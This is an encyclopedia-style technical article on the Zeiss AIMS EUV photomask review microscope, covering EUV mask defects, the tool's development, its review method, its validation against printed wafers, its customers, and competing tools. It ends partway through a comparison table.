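# Zeiss AIMS EUV, the system that reviews EUV photomask defects at 13.5 nm

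## EUV masks, their defects and the origin of AIMS EUV

AIMS EUV is a microscope for checking photomasks, the plates that carry the patterns of computer chips. AIMS stands for Aerial Image Measurement System. Carl Zeiss SMT, the semiconductor business of the German optics group ZEISS, makes the microscope for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints chip patterns with 13.5 nm light. It images a suspected mask defect with the same light and at the same angles as the scanner, the machine that projects the mask pattern onto a silicon wafer. A mask maker can judge from the image whether the defect will appear on the wafer.

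Manufacturers build a chip layer by layer, and each layer needs a mask. A finished chip takes 20 to 60 masks, according to *Aerial imaging technology for photomask qualification* (2012), an overview by Garetto, Scherübl and Peters of Zeiss. The pattern on the mask is four times larger than on the wafer. A scanner prints it several hundred times across each wafer, and one mask typically serves for 5,000 to 50,000 wafers, so even 5,000 wafers require a million or more exposures. A speck of dust on a wafer spoils one or two chips, but a printable defect on a mask recurs at the same spot in every exposure. If the mask holds a single large chip, every chip has the fault.

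### How an EUV mask is built

All materials, including air, absorb light at 13.5 nm, so EUV scanners use mirrors in a vacuum, and the mask itself is a mirror. The manufacturer makes it by coating a flat glass plate, the substrate, with a multilayer of 40 to 80 pairs of molybdenum and silicon films, about 3 nm and 4 nm thick respectively (Barty, Goldberg and colleagues, 2006, *Multilayer defects nucleated by substrate pits*). Each pair reflects only a little light, but a pair is about half a wavelength thick, so the reflections from successive pairs return in phase and add up. With more than 40 pairs, the reflectivity comes close to its theoretical limit of 70%.

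A thin capping layer protects the multilayer mirror, and the absorber, a film that absorbs EUV light, lies on top. The mask maker etches the chip pattern into the absorber, removing it wherever the mirror should reflect light toward the wafer. Before etching, the plate is called a mask blank.

### Defects in the absorber and defects in the mirror

Absorber defects are places where the patterned film lacks material that should block light, or has material where there should be none. A particle on an open area has a similar effect to leftover absorber. Masks for the older 193 nm lithography have these defects too. Garetto and colleagues estimate that any defect larger than about a quarter of the smallest open structure could ruin the chip. Lines 16 nm wide on the wafer are 64 nm wide on the mask, so the threshold for them is a mask defect of about 16 nm.

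Multilayer defects occur only on EUV masks. Most start as a bump or pit at the boundary between the substrate and the multilayer. The films deposited on top partly smooth it out but still leave a shallow hill or dent in the finished mirror. That spot still reflects light, but the light returns slightly early or late. In its glossary entry *Phase defect*, Lasertec, a Japanese maker of inspection equipment, defines a phase defect as a flaw that shifts the phase of the reflected light, and an "amplitude defect" as one that weakens the light.

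Bumps and pits also act like tiny lenses. A bump looks sharper when the focus moves to one side of the mask surface and nearly vanishes when it moves to the other side, which is where a pit looks sharper. An image taken only at best focus can therefore understate the damage.

### Why the wavelength matters

A short calculation shows how little height it takes to disturb the image. Light strikes an EUV mask almost head-on, about 6° from the perpendicular. Where the mirror stands higher by h, the light travels a path shorter by 2h, once on the way down and once on the way back. A path difference of one wavelength λ is a full cycle of 2π, so the phase shift is

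Δφ ≈ 2π × 2h/λ = 4πh/λ.

At 13.5 nm, a step of a quarter wavelength, about 3.4 nm, shifts the reflected light by half a wave, so it cancels light from the surrounding area where the two overlap on the wafer. This calculation treats the mirror as a single surface that moves as a whole. Real defects are rounded and change shape through the depth of the stack, so the calculation gives the scale of the effect but cannot predict how a defect will print.

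Experiments suggest the same scale or a smaller one. *Actinic phase defect detection and printability analysis for patterned EUVL mask* (2010) reports that multilayer defects only 1.5 nm high shift the phase and are likely to print. The formula gives a phase shift of about 80° for that height. Goldberg, Mochi and Liang, of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Intel, warn that even lower defects may significantly disrupt the image.

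Such a step barely shifts the phase of light at longer wavelengths. By the same formula, 3.4 nm of height shifts 266 nm light by 9° and 488 nm light by 5°. Light at these wavelengths also doesn't get far into the mirror. Barty and colleagues gave the depth at which the light's intensity falls to 1% as 250 nm for EUV, 52 nm for the 488 nm laser and 20 nm for the 266 nm laser. Commercial inspection tools used both laser wavelengths at the time. A stack of 40 pairs is about 280 nm thick, so the lasers probe little more than its upper part.

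The same group cut rows of pits, 2 to 200 nm deep, into a multilayer with an ion beam and coated a second multilayer over them. They scanned the plate with a commercial 488 nm laser tool and with an EUV beam at Berkeley. The signals roughly agreed, but the EUV beam detected a significant number of pits that the laser tool did not report. The comparison was not quite even, since the laser tool ran with a high detection threshold to avoid false alarms and worked at least forty times faster.

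Another of their results is more relevant to AIMS EUV. When they tested which pits printed on wafers, they found that every pit that printed had given a clear EUV signal, but so had many that did not. Scanning with EUV light could therefore find the harmful defects but could not distinguish them from the harmless ones. The scan measured only how much light a small spot reflected or scattered, and did not form the image that a wafer would receive.

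Electron microscopes resolve much finer detail than light microscopes, but they too can give a wrong idea of how a defect will print. Goldberg and Mochi's 2010 survey, *Wavelength-Specific Reflections*, describes work at the Japanese company NTT in which defects that stood out under an electron microscope hardly affected the EUV image. Mochi (2010) concludes that neither electron microscopy nor deep-ultraviolet light can guarantee a correct prediction of EUV printing.

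Perlitz, Peters and colleagues (2015) argue in *Actinic Review of EUV Masks* that only imaging with actinic light, meaning light of the exposure wavelength, can settle whether a defect prints. Most of them worked for Zeiss, which was selling the instrument. Goldberg and Mochi, who built their own EUV microscopes, make the milder claim that non-EUV tools can find most defects, but that using them to predict how a defect prints is "a highly uncertain task". The physics supports at least this milder claim. A mask maker can also get the answer with actinic light by exposing a test wafer in a scanner, so needing EUV light does not necessarily mean needing AIMS EUV.

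### From blank to finished mask

Inspection searches a whole mask for possible defects. Review takes close-up images of a known site to determine the defect's printability, which is whether, and by how much, it changes the pattern on the wafer. AIMS EUV is a review system that records the aerial image, the pattern of light intensity that the scanner's optics would form at the wafer, before the light-sensitive resist reacts to it.

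The microscope could not take over mask inspection because its field of view is only about 10 µm square. Covering a mask area of 142 mm by 142 mm would take about 200 million images. At one second per image, the exposure time Zeiss projected in 2010, this would take more than six years.

Work on a mask begins with inspection of the blank. If the mask maker knows where the buried defects are, it can sometimes shift the pattern so that absorber covers them. An electron beam then writes the pattern into a resist, and etching transfers it to the absorber. Next, an inspection tool scans the patterned mask and lists the coordinates of suspected defects, accurate to about 1 µm. The review microscope compares the aerial image of each listed site with that of a defect-free copy of the same feature. Harmless defects can stay. For the others, a repair tool uses an electron beam and reactive gases to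 remove absorber or deposit new material, and the microscope then reviews the repaired site. If the repairs pass and the mask meets its other specifications, the mask maker can release the mask to the chip factory.

A test print could in principle replace both reviews. Garetto and colleagues explain that mask makers wanted an alternative because mask shops usually operate apart from chip factories and have no scanner or wafer line, and nobody would buy either just to verify repairs.

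### Development from 1994 to 2017

That problem predates EUV, and ZEISS dates its first AIMS delivery to 1994. The instrument, the MSM 100, was a modified ultraviolet microscope whose operator changed the illumination apertures by hand. An automated version followed in 2000, and ZEISS released new models as scanners moved to 193 nm light and then to immersion, which puts water between the lens and the wafer.

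EUV required a new design, with mirrors instead of lenses, a plasma light source and the whole optical path in vacuum. Before Zeiss, the British company Exitech developed a commercial EUV mask microscope, the RIM-13, but went bankrupt in 2006, weeks to months before delivery. Goldberg and Mochi think the field lost several years of momentum and funding as a result. By 2010 the best images came from a research microscope at Berkeley that typically needed 45 seconds per image and depended on a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a building. Goldberg and Mochi welcomed Zeiss's plan but called its specifications "very aggressive" and advised the industry to keep funding alternatives.

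Chipmakers largely funded the development of AIMS EUV. In July 2010 Zeiss agreed with SEMATECH, a research consortium of the chip industry, to carry out a feasibility study, with the main development to follow under a separate contract (optics.org, *SEMATECH, Carl Zeiss to develop EUV tool*, 2010). Through its mask infrastructure programme, EMI, SEMATECH planned to fund better blank inspection by 2011, an EUV version of AIMS by 2014 and a pattern inspection tool by 2015. In 2011 Intel, Samsung, GLOBALFOUNDRIES and TSMC signed the agreement to support AIMS EUV. Garetto and colleagues state that the consortium prefinanced the development, but the amount it paid is not public.

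Two of the four had placed orders by April 2012, according to Solid State Technology's *Major semiconductor makers order EUV lithography metrology tool from Carl Zeiss* (2012), which does not name them. At the time, Zeiss expected to deliver the first production-ready system in the third quarter of 2014.

It missed that date by more than two years. The prototype recorded its first EUV images in December 2013, and Zeiss announced them in February 2014. They showed mask structures of 64 nm, equivalent to 16 nm on the wafer (optics.org, *Zeiss signals EUV metrology progress*, 2014). Zeiss completed the prototype's hardware late in 2014, and from April 2015 the consortium's members could send in masks for measurement. In October 2016, *EUV Mask infrastructure* (Peters, Perlitz and colleagues, 2016) still listed four systems in integration at Zeiss, the prototype and three for customers. The first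 commercial system was at a customer's site by about 2017. The delay probably did less harm than it might seem, because EUV lithography was late too. In 2010 the industry had expected volume production by 2015, but by 2016 it was expecting the first chips in 2018. A second generation, AIMS EUV 3.0, was on the market by September 2025 (ZEISS, 2025).

### ASML's part

There is no direct evidence for the claim that ASML, the Dutch maker of EUV scanners, supported this development. ASML was not among the four chipmakers that backed the project. Perlitz and colleagues thank only SEMATECH and the EMI consortium, for support and contributions. However, Solid State Technology mentions unnamed "external partners", so ASML could have made a contribution that neither ASML nor Zeiss has made public.

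The contributor it names is the department of Zeiss SMT that makes scanner optics. This suggests an indirect link to ASML, because Zeiss builds the optics of ASML's scanners and also used its most advanced mirror-making processes for AIMS EUV. ASML's orders helped sustain that expertise, but this does not show that ASML paid for the microscope or helped design it.

ASML's later investment in Zeiss had another purpose. In November 2016 ASML (2016) announced that it would buy 24.9% of Carl Zeiss SMT for €1 billion in cash. It also promised about €220 million for research and development and about €540 million for capital spending and the supply chain, over six years. The stated aim was to develop optics for High-NA scanners, which collect light over a wider range of angles and so print finer detail. Optics.org, in *Field upgrades fill out ASML's EUV order book* (2017), described the stake as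 a way to lower Zeiss's risk in developing a technology likely to have a single customer. ASML did not mention AIMS, and the first customer systems were already in Zeiss's halls. Regulators approved the deal in June 2017, according to ASML (2017). Since then ASML has owned part of the company that makes AIMS EUV and has been entitled to a share of its dividends, but that is different from having supported the system's development.

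The closest thing to joint work was in European research programmes. ASML coordinated PIn3S, a project of 23 partners that started in October 2019. *ECSEL JU Project PIn3S*, a summary by the industry association AENEAS, lists mask repair among the project's aims and Zeiss SMT among its participants, but the Zeiss tasks it describes concern scanner optics. Zeiss and the Belgian research institute imec did use an AIMS EUV within the project, to compare its images with wafers printed on an ASML scanner, though the instrument was already a finished product by then. In a later EU project, 14AMI, Zeiss worked on simulating aerial images from electron-microscope pictures. *14 Angstroms Module Integration*, the project's 2023–24 report on CORDIS, names the German research institute Fraunhofer IISB as Zeiss's partner in that task.

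## How a mask defect is reviewed and a repair approved

The mask reaches AIMS EUV in a protective pod, with the inspection tool's list of coordinates for suspected defects. One handling system takes the mask from the load port, and a second, inside the vacuum, places it on a stage, which moves to the first site. The coordinates are accurate enough for the defect to appear in the image.

### Matching the scanner's optics

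A Low-NA scanner has a numerical aperture (NA) of 0.33 at the wafer and shrinks the pattern by a factor of four, so it collects a narrower cone of light from the mask, with an NA of 0.33/4 = 0.0825. AIMS EUV collects the same cone but magnifies the image onto a camera.

The blur in an optical image scales with λ/NA, which is 41 nm at the wafer and 164 nm at the mask. A 16 nm line on the wafer and the matching 64 nm line on the mask are each 0.39 times the corresponding λ/NA, so both images blur the line to the same degree. A microscope with a larger NA would give a sharper image, but it would show detail that the scanner cannot transfer to the wafer.

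The illumination setting must also match the scanner's. Dense parallel lines often print best under a dipole setting, which lights the mask from two opposite groups of angles. An annular setting uses a ring of angles. In the first generation, each setting was a separate aperture plate stored in the vacuum, and the mask-handling system also exchanged these plates. The prototype had five: conventional, annular, two dipoles at right angles, and a four-part setting called quasar.

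A third adjustment depends on where the defect lies. The scanner lights the mask at a slant through an arc-shaped slit, so the direction of the central ray, called the chief ray, turns gradually from one end of the slit to the other. The absorber's shadows change with it, so the same defect can print differently at the centre and edge of the mask. Perlitz and colleagues describe how AIMS EUV imitates this effect by moving its illumination and imaging apertures together, to a position set by the site's x coordinate, which runs from −52 mm to +52 mm.

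The microscope then searches for best focus, either at every site or once at the start of a job, and corrects the images for unevenness in its plasma light source. Under the original specification, it records seven images per site, one at best focus and three on each side of it. The out-of-focus images are needed because a wafer is never perfectly flat, and a bump or pit buried in the mask may show its full effect only out of focus. Software can use the series to plot line width against focus and work out how much focus error the pattern tolerates.

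Focus scales roughly with the square of the reduction, so moving a Low-NA mask by 2 µm in the microscope corresponds to a focus error of 2 µm/16, or 125 nm, at the wafer.

### Imitating a High-NA scanner

High-NA scanners shrink the pattern by a factor of four across the scan direction and eight along it. Wischmeier, Graeupner and colleagues (2021), who presented the optics for Zeiss, explain that with fourfold reduction along the scan, light would strike the mask so obliquely that shadowing would reduce contrast too much. The table shows how this affects a microscope that must reproduce the imaging of both standard and high-NA scanners, calculated from the published NA and reduction values.

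| | Low-NA | High-NA, across the scan | High-NA, along the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction | 4× | 4× | 8× |
| NA on the mask side | 0.0825 | 0.1375 | 0.069 |
| Mask width of a 16 nm wafer feature | 64 nm | 64 nm | 128 nm |
| Mask-side focus shift equal to 50 nm at the wafer | 0.8 µm | 0.8 µm | 3.2 µm |

Zeiss kept projection optics that magnify equally in both directions and used an elliptical aperture to match the High-NA cone of light. Software can rescale the image to wafer proportions.

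Focus is harder, as the last row shows. A single movement of the mask cannot be both 0.8 µm and 3.2 µm, so an ordinary focus series would be wrong in at least one direction. In *ZEISS AIMS EUV high-NA for actinic mask review* (2023), Zeiss presented a concept for emulating the scanner's defocus. The emulation also has to account for the blocked centre of the High-NA scanner's aperture and for the loss of contrast that occurs when light meets the wafer at steep angles. This loss doesn't arise by itself in a magnifying microscope, because the rays reach the camera almost parallel.

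### From aperture plates to Digital FlexIllu

With physical plates, each new illumination setting needs a new plate, and scanners can now use far more settings than a set of plates can cover. *High NA EUV imaging challenges and outlook* describes an illuminator that builds custom settings out of discrete spots of light. Chipmakers often optimise such a setting together with the mask pattern.

Digital FlexIllu replaces the new plate with a calculation. According to *The power of algorithmic employed in a metrology system* (2022), it combines an adapted version of the instrument's built-in metrology with an algorithm and needs no new hardware. Standard imaging theory shows why this is possible. Light from different points of the illumination does not interfere, so the complete aerial image is a weighted sum of the images that the individual directions would produce:

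I(x, y) = Σ Sⱼ Iⱼ(x, y),

where Sⱼ is the strength of direction j and Iⱼ is the image it gives alone. Anyone who can measure or calculate the separate images can add them up for a setting that no plate provides. This is the general principle, and Zeiss's algorithm may take a different route. In either case the verdict then depends on a computed image, and so on the software as well as the optics.

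Digital FlexIllu predates version 3.0, although ZEISS's *AIMS® EUV 3.0* (2026) presents it as a key feature of the new generation and claims that it can emulate any setting. The timeline in ZEISS's *30 years of AIMS®* dates it to 2022, and ZEISS's *Ensuring defect-free photomasks* lists it, together with a High-NA upgrade, among the extensions for AIMS EUV. ZEISS stated at the launch of version 3.0 that the system keeps its predecessor's optical design. Its advance appears to be more in speed and cost than in how it forms the image.

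### The 5% limit and a doubtful pass

To measure a line width, or critical dimension (CD), in an aerial image, software sets a brightness threshold that represents the exposure at which the resist reacts. The CD is the distance between the points where the image crosses that threshold. The software measures it at the defect and at a defect-free reference. Peters and colleagues show a limit of ±5% for the difference between the two CDs.

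For example, if lines are 64 nm wide on the mask and 16 nm wide on the wafer, five per cent of the width is 3.2 nm at mask scale and 0.8 nm at wafer scale. Both figures describe the width of the line in the aerial image, not of the absorber. Near the resolution limit, an absorber edge misplaced by 3.2 nm can change the printed line by more than 0.8 nm. In that case, measuring the absorber with an electron microscope and dividing by four would understate the change in the printed line.

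Suppose the microscope measures a change of 2.9 nm, or 4.5%. The site passes, but it is only 0.3 nm below the limit. Zeiss's specification allows CD readings to scatter by 1.5 nm at mask scale (three standard deviations), so one standard deviation is 0.5 nm. The change is the difference between two readings, so if their errors are independent, its standard deviation is √2 × 0.5, or about 0.7 nm. Assuming normally distributed errors and no earlier information about the defect, the chance that the true change exceeds the limit is about one in three.

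Averaging four readings of the defect and four of the reference halves the scatter and lowers the chance to about one in five. To keep the risk near 2% with single readings, a mask maker would have to reject anything above about 1.8 nm, or 2.8%. Averaging does not reduce an error that is the same in every reading, such as one caused by the wrong illumination setting.

### Repair and second review

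A site that fails goes to an electron-beam repair tool, such as Zeiss's MeRiT. Removing surplus absorber is riskier on an EUV mask than on older masks because the mirror lies directly underneath. *EUV repair process optimization and integration* reports that, without a capping layer, the mirror etches much faster than the absorber. A ruthenium cap makes the etch one or two orders of magnitude more selective for the absorber, but earlier manufacturing steps can damage or contaminate the cap.

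Repairs can also overcorrect a defect. Peters and colleagues show one in which the tool deposited too much material, and they compare electron-microscope images of repaired sites with aerial images of the same sites.

The electron beam cannot simply remove a bump or pit buried under the mirror, but the mask maker can compensate by trimming the nearby absorber so that the right amount of light reaches the wafer. Because the buried defect changes the phase of the light, a trim that restores the line at best focus may still leave it too wide or too narrow on either side of that focus. The second review therefore needs images at several focus settings, like the first. If the site fails again, the mask returns to the repair tool.

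### Repeatability, speed and particles

The most detailed public test data come from the prototype and date from 2015. To test repeatability, Zeiss measured a pattern of dense lines ten times and evaluated the CD in 25 regions across the field of view. The scatter stayed below the 1.5 nm specification in every region.

However, this was a selected best result, which showed what the optics could achieve rather than what a mask shop could expect every day. Perlitz, Peters and colleagues (2015), in *Status and recent achievements of the AIMS™ EUV System for Actinic Review*, call it "champion data without outliers" and add that such data still took a lot of preparation.

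The same slides give run rates of 24, 23, 31 and 43 sites an hour for successive measurement campaigns by consortium members, the last figure combining two campaigns. The campaigns covered 241, 313, 301 and 521 sites. These rates are not directly comparable with the specification, because each campaign mixed settings that pass little light with settings that pass more, and the chart does not give the proportions. The specification required at least 27.5 sites an hour with a dipole, which passes less light and so needs longer exposures, and 51 with an annular setting. Part of the rise from 24 to 43 could reflect a different mixture of settings, although Zeiss attributes it to better software. At the specified rates, 100 sites would take about two to four hours.

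In the third test, which covered handling, Zeiss moved a mask blank from the load port to the stage and back 142 times and counted an average of 0.19 added particles per cycle, or about 27 in all. The cycles included no stage movements or measurements. The count covered only particles larger than 100 nm, so it is of little use for estimating how many of the smallest harmful ones were added, which are about 16 nm across for 64 nm lines.

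By October 2016, Peters and colleagues had reported fewer than one added particle per cycle, including full measurement cycles. They also said that CD repeatability met specification and that the prototype's throughput exceeded specification.

Zeiss has since reported throughput as ratios instead of rates, saying that version 3.0 triples mask throughput and that upgrades double the throughput of first-generation systems. Neither ratio gives a reliable figure for sites per hour, because the time per mask also includes loading, focusing and changing the illumination.

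In February 2026 ZEISS also announced an option to measure wafer-level critical dimension (CD), for pilot customers that year. The idea comes from older AIMS models. *Wafer level CD metrology on photomasks using aerial imaging technology* explains that line widths measured in aerial images include optical effects that an electron microscope cannot measure on the mask. A mask maker could use these measurements to check how evenly a whole mask will print, as well as to judge single defects.

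### Agreement with printed wafers

Two published studies compared AIMS EUV images with wafers printed on ASML scanners, and both support the method. For *Printability and actinic AIMS review of programmed mask blank defects* (2017), Matham, Corliss and colleagues built pits and bumps into a test mask and used it to print wafers on an NXE:3300 scanner. They found that the AIMS images, combined with a simple resist threshold, accurately predicted the printed shapes.

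Zeiss and imec's joint work used defects typical of the 3 nm chip generation. In *EUV Mask Defect Inspection for the 3nm Technology Node*, Hermans, Heil and colleagues (2023) examined lines with deliberate bulges and printed them on an NXE:3400B. At a pitch (line-to-line distance) of 36 nm on the wafer, AIMS EUV could predict the width of the printed defect and whether it would bridge neighbouring lines.

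At a 32 nm pitch, bridges appeared earlier and the printed defects grew more than the team had expected. Hermans and colleagues conclude that masks for the finer pitch need a tighter limit on the size of such bulges. A mask maker therefore has to check a defect limit against wafers before using it for another pattern.

Zeiss employees co-wrote both studies, and both used programmed defects, whose position and intended size were known beforehand. Neither study was designed to measure how often a review with the microscope passes a natural defect that later prints, or fails one that does not, and a mask shop would want to know this too.

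Some evidence about natural defects comes from SHARP, the EUV research microscope at Berkeley. *EUV actinic brightfield mask microscopy for predicting printed defect images* (2015) compared electron-microscope images of the mask, EUV images and images of the printed wafer for 25 defects, and found that the EUV images were predictive of the printed defects. This supports review at 13.5 nm in general, but the study did not test Zeiss's instrument. Erik Hosler of GLOBALFOUNDRIES assessed AIMS EUV and SHARP for judging blank defects in an October 2015 talk. Perlitz and colleagues announce the talk in their slides but give no results from it.

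### Where an aerial image can mislead

The aerial image does not show how the resist will respond to the light. Two resists can respond differently to the same light, and a single resist's response varies between exposures because the number of photons that reach a small area varies at random.

For *EUV reticle print verification with advanced broadband optical wafer inspection* (2017), Sanapala, Cross and colleagues at the inspection company KLA-Tencor and imec printed programmed defects many times on the same wafer. The largest defects appeared every time, but some smaller ones appeared at only 11%, 44% or 89% of the places where the team looked. An aerial image shows the average light intensity, so it leads to a single verdict even when a borderline defect may ruin one chip but not the next.

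Adding a resist model to the review image can make it match the wafer print more closely. *Realizing EUV photomask defectivity qualification by actinic mask review system* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports a good match between prints and images from another EUV review microscope with several such models added. The models need calibration on wafers, so they reduce the number of test prints but do not eliminate them.

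Roughness in the mask's mirror makes the image grainy, an effect called speckle. Peters and colleagues found that the grain moved with the mask, which rules out the camera as its source. The same roughness affects the scanner's image, so speckle is partly a true feature of the mask. But it also makes nominally identical lines look slightly different, so the choice of reference can make a defect seem better or worse than it is. If the measured change varies noticeably with the reference, speckle is a likely cause.

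A wrong illumination setting is harder to notice because the images may be sharp and repeatable but still show a line differently from how any scanner would print it. Comparing them with a wafer exposed under the intended setting would reveal the error.

Review is also limited to the sites on its list. In the Berkeley comparison, inspection of the blank had located 23 of the 25 defects. The other two were found only because they recurred on printed wafers, so a review microscope working from the blank inspection's list would have missed them. They may have arisen after that inspection, so the inspection tool did not necessarily overlook them.

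### When a print check is the better choice

A print check can find such defects. The chip factory exposes many copies of the mask pattern on a wafer, develops the resist and scans the wafer with an optical inspection tool. Software keeps only the faults that recur at the same position across the copies, and an electron microscope then images them. The result includes the effects of the real scanner, illumination and resist.

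Sanapala and colleagues recommend print checks for masks already in use at a chip factory. Particles and films can build up on a mask over time, and a test wafer reveals the ones that affect printing. The mask can stay in the scanner, which avoids the particles that extra handling might add. Some masks also have a thin protective membrane, called a pellicle, that blocks the 193 nm light of conventional inspection tools but lets EUV light through. This is a stronger reason to prefer a print check to 193 nm inspection than to EUV review, because Lu and colleagues also reviewed defects through a pellicle.

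Wafer inspection can also miss defects. On one resist, a 38 nm defect barely stood out from the background in KLA-Tencor's tool, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.2. When Sanapala and colleagues changed the layer under the resist, the ratio rose to 4.2, and the tool flagged 50 recurring natural defects instead of 29. A clean result with the original layers would therefore have been weaker evidence that there were no defects.

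The main drawback of judging a defect by wafer printing is the time it takes, which Lu and colleagues put at almost three days. Exposure can account for little of that, because production EUV scanners handle more than a hundred wafers an hour. One test wafer takes minutes of scanner time, plus the time to load and set up the mask, so the rest must go on wafer processing, inspection and waiting. The test exposure still interrupts production on the factory's most expensive machine.

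The delay matters most for repairs. A site that needs three attempts would take about nine days to approve with test wafers alone, whereas a review microscope in the mask shop can image the site again within minutes of loading the mask. For a new resist, a new pattern or a mask that may have picked up dirt in the factory, the three-day wafer test provides information that can't be obtained from a list of known sites.

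## Who has the system, what it costs and whether there is another supplier

ZEISS does not publish how many AIMS EUV systems it has delivered, so outsiders can only work out a minimum, mostly from what ZEISS chooses to announce.

### At least five systems

In October 2016 the first three customer systems were still at Zeiss, but Peters and colleagues reported that one had met its main performance targets and was being disassembled for delivery. Na, Lee and other mask developers at Samsung wrote in *Application of actinic mask review system* (2017) that no mask shop in the world had a commercial EUV review system and that the only AIMS EUV available was a pre-production system at Zeiss. Their paper came from a conference held in early 2017, so the first delivery probably took place around then.

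The next firm figure is from September 2025, when ZEISS announced that the first two AIMS EUV 3.0 systems were running at two chipmakers, which it did not name. With the three early systems, that makes at least five, if ZEISS delivered all three. It probably did, because it built them for specific customers and still offers upgrades for the first generation.

Zeiss has delivered at least five systems, and some of the older ones may no longer be in use. The total delivered is almost certainly higher, because chipmakers began mass production with EUV in the late 2010s and it is hard to believe that Zeiss sold no more systems until 2025.

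In February 2026 ZEISS stated that version 3.0 "serves all leading semiconductor manufacturers globally". In *ASML lines up Intel, TSMC and Samsung behind 12-inch masks*, DIGITIMES reporter Chen (2026) counts those three companies as the leading-edge chipmakers. If each had its own 3.0 system by February, the minimum number of systems rises to six, or to seven if the memory maker SK Hynix also had one. But "serves" could include customers who had only placed an order, so the documented minimum remains five.

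The number of EUV scanners is not a sound basis for estimating how many AIMS EUV systems exist. An ASML speaker, quoted in the newsletter that carried Na and colleagues' paper, put the number of installed scanners at 14 in 2017, compared with Zeiss's three customer microscopes. That ratio may have changed, because one mask shop can supply many scanners, its workload depends more on the number of new masks than on the number of wafers, and each 3.0 system handles about three times as many masks as its predecessor.

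### Who the owners are

Neither ZEISS announcement names a customer. Intel, Samsung, GLOBALFOUNDRIES and TSMC backed the development, so they are obvious candidates to have bought first-generation systems, but their backing does not prove that each of them did.

장 (2026), *자이스, 용인에 첫 반도체 센터…韓고객과 패키징 협력 강화*, a report by the news site ZDNet Korea, lists a related article from 8 September 2025. According to that article's headline, ZEISS's newest EUV photomask tool would go into production use in South Korea in the second half of that year. ZEISS announced its first two 3.0 systems on the same day, so one of them may have been in Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix are the likely customers. A headline is weak evidence, and this one does not identify the buyer.

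The customer centre that ZEISS opened in Yongin in July 2026 does not add to the count of AIMS EUV systems. It opened with an X-ray system for inspecting chip packages and a machine that corrects warped wafers. ZEISS also plans to install a mask repair tool there.

### No reliable price

No reliable price for AIMS EUV appears to be public. Chipmakers' stock-exchange filings rarely show what a single machine costs. DIGITIMES reported a 2016 filing in which TSMC disclosed equipment purchases worth about US$670 million from Applied Materials, ASML and Ebara, none of which makes AIMS EUV. A filing that named Zeiss would reveal the price only if it also gave the number of systems and listed repair tools and service contracts separately.

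According to heise online's *EUV Lithography*, SK Hynix had to report its €6.9 billion order for ASML scanners to the Korean financial regulator because of its size. An order for one mask microscope could easily be too small to require such a report, but tender notices, subsidy records and the Japanese trade press may still contain a cost figure.

A buyer or analyst should leave the price blank until a figure for this system turns up. The price of an EUV scanner is no guide, because a scanner needs much larger optics and a far stronger light source. Market-research revenue estimates don't help either, because the same estimate gives a price four times higher if Zeiss sold five systems than if it sold twenty. What the first customers paid could also mislead, since the consortium had prefinanced the development.

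### Samsung's own microscope

In its papers, Zeiss has described AIMS EUV as unique. But Samsung built a microscope for its own mask shop, and in 2017 Na and colleagues at Samsung called it the "first and unique" defect review tool installed in a mask shop.

The microscope worked quite differently from AIMS EUV. It produced its light by high-harmonic generation, in which an infrared laser fires very short pulses into a gas and the gas emits light at multiples of the laser's frequency. The optics selected the 59th multiple, which has a wavelength of about 13.5 nm. A zone plate, a small disc of concentric rings that diffracts light, focused it to a spot 82 nm wide on the mask. The stage moved the mask under the spot while a detector measured the reflected light, and software assembled the image point by point. Samsung chose an NA and an illumination setting to match ASML's NXE:3300 scanner.

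In the most telling test, two repaired defects both looked clean under an electron microscope. In the EUV images, however, the line width differed from its surroundings by 2.9% at one site and 18.6% at the other. Only the first repair would pass under the 5% limit that Zeiss has used.

In another test, Samsung shifted a mask pattern to hide 26 buried defects under the absorber. It hid 25, but about a third of the other remained exposed. The electron microscope showed nothing there, whereas Samsung's EUV microscope showed a bridge between neighbouring lines. Samsung could therefore already use its EUV microscope to make the kind of judgement that mask makers make with AIMS EUV.

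But scanning takes time. An image 1 µm square with points 10 nm apart has 10,000 points. Samsung's laser fired 1,000 pulses a second, so even with one pulse per point an image took at least ten seconds. Seven images at different focus settings would take at least 70 seconds, which limits the microscope to about 51 sites an hour, even without counting time for moving, focusing or averaging. That is no more than Zeiss specified for AIMS EUV with an annular setting, and the AIMS EUV field of view covers a hundred times the area. Na and colleagues also still planned to make the line-width measurements more repeatable.

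### The rivals on sale

Samsung built its microscope for itself, but two other companies now offer EUV review systems for sale. One is EUV Tech, a maker of EUV measuring equipment in Martinez, California. In February 2025 it introduced a new generation of its AIRES microscope, which it described as ready for high-volume manufacturing (EUV Tech, 2025). AIRES uses zone plates to form a highly magnified image of the mask. It can swap them automatically, which EUV Tech says allows a rapid switch to High-NA imaging.

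Zone plates are small and much simpler than a set of precision mirrors, which supports EUV Tech's claim that AIRES takes up less space and costs less to own. But a zone plate's focal length depends on the wavelength, so the image blurs unless the light has a very narrow spectrum. Samsung's source was narrow enough, with a bandwidth of about 1/307 of the wavelength. EUV Tech has not disclosed what light source AIRES uses, and its announcement gives no price, throughput or customer. The announcement is good evidence that the product is on offer, but not that a mask shop relies on it.

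The other rival is ESOL, a South Korean company that a former Samsung employee, Kim Byung-gook, founded in 2018. Kim said that ESOL's mask review microscope, SREM, was already generating revenue (Kang, 2023, *ESOL to showcase prototype Gen 2 EUV equipment this year*). SREM scans the mask with a fine EUV spot, as Samsung's microscope did. ESOL was also developing FREM, which Kang describes as a "full-field" microscope.

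By October 2025 ESOL had become the second company in the world to commercialise EUV defect review, according to Asia Business Daily's *Wonju City Opens the Future with Cutting-Edge EUV Industry*, which spells the company's name "Isol". The article also credits ESOL with supplying mask companies around the world but does not name any. It covers an investment agreement between ESOL and the city of Wonju, both of which had reason to present the company favourably.

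According to an undated profile in the Korean company directory Komachine, ESOL beat Zeiss to a contract with Japan's largest photomask manufacturer, and FREM has specifications comparable to those of AIMS EUV 3.0 and can handle an NA of 0.55. The sale is a company claim that no independent report seems to confirm, and the profile is inconsistent about whether ESOL has supplied the tool or only secured a contract to supply it. The profile also gives FREM's full name as "Flex Ray EUV Microscope", so the design may have changed since 2023.

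ESOL has money to develop its products. It raised 35 billion won in 2022, and *South Korea's ESOL secures funding to challenge EUV supply chain dominance* reports another 74 billion won in 2025. At the exchange rate used in the article, the two rounds come to about US$80 million. ESOL has to spread this over several products, including tools that test pellicles.

| | Optics | Light source | High-NA support | Evidence of use |
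|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS EUV 3.0 | Mirrors, full image on a camera | Plasma | Yes, on the same system as Low-NA | Running at chipmakers, according to ZEISS |
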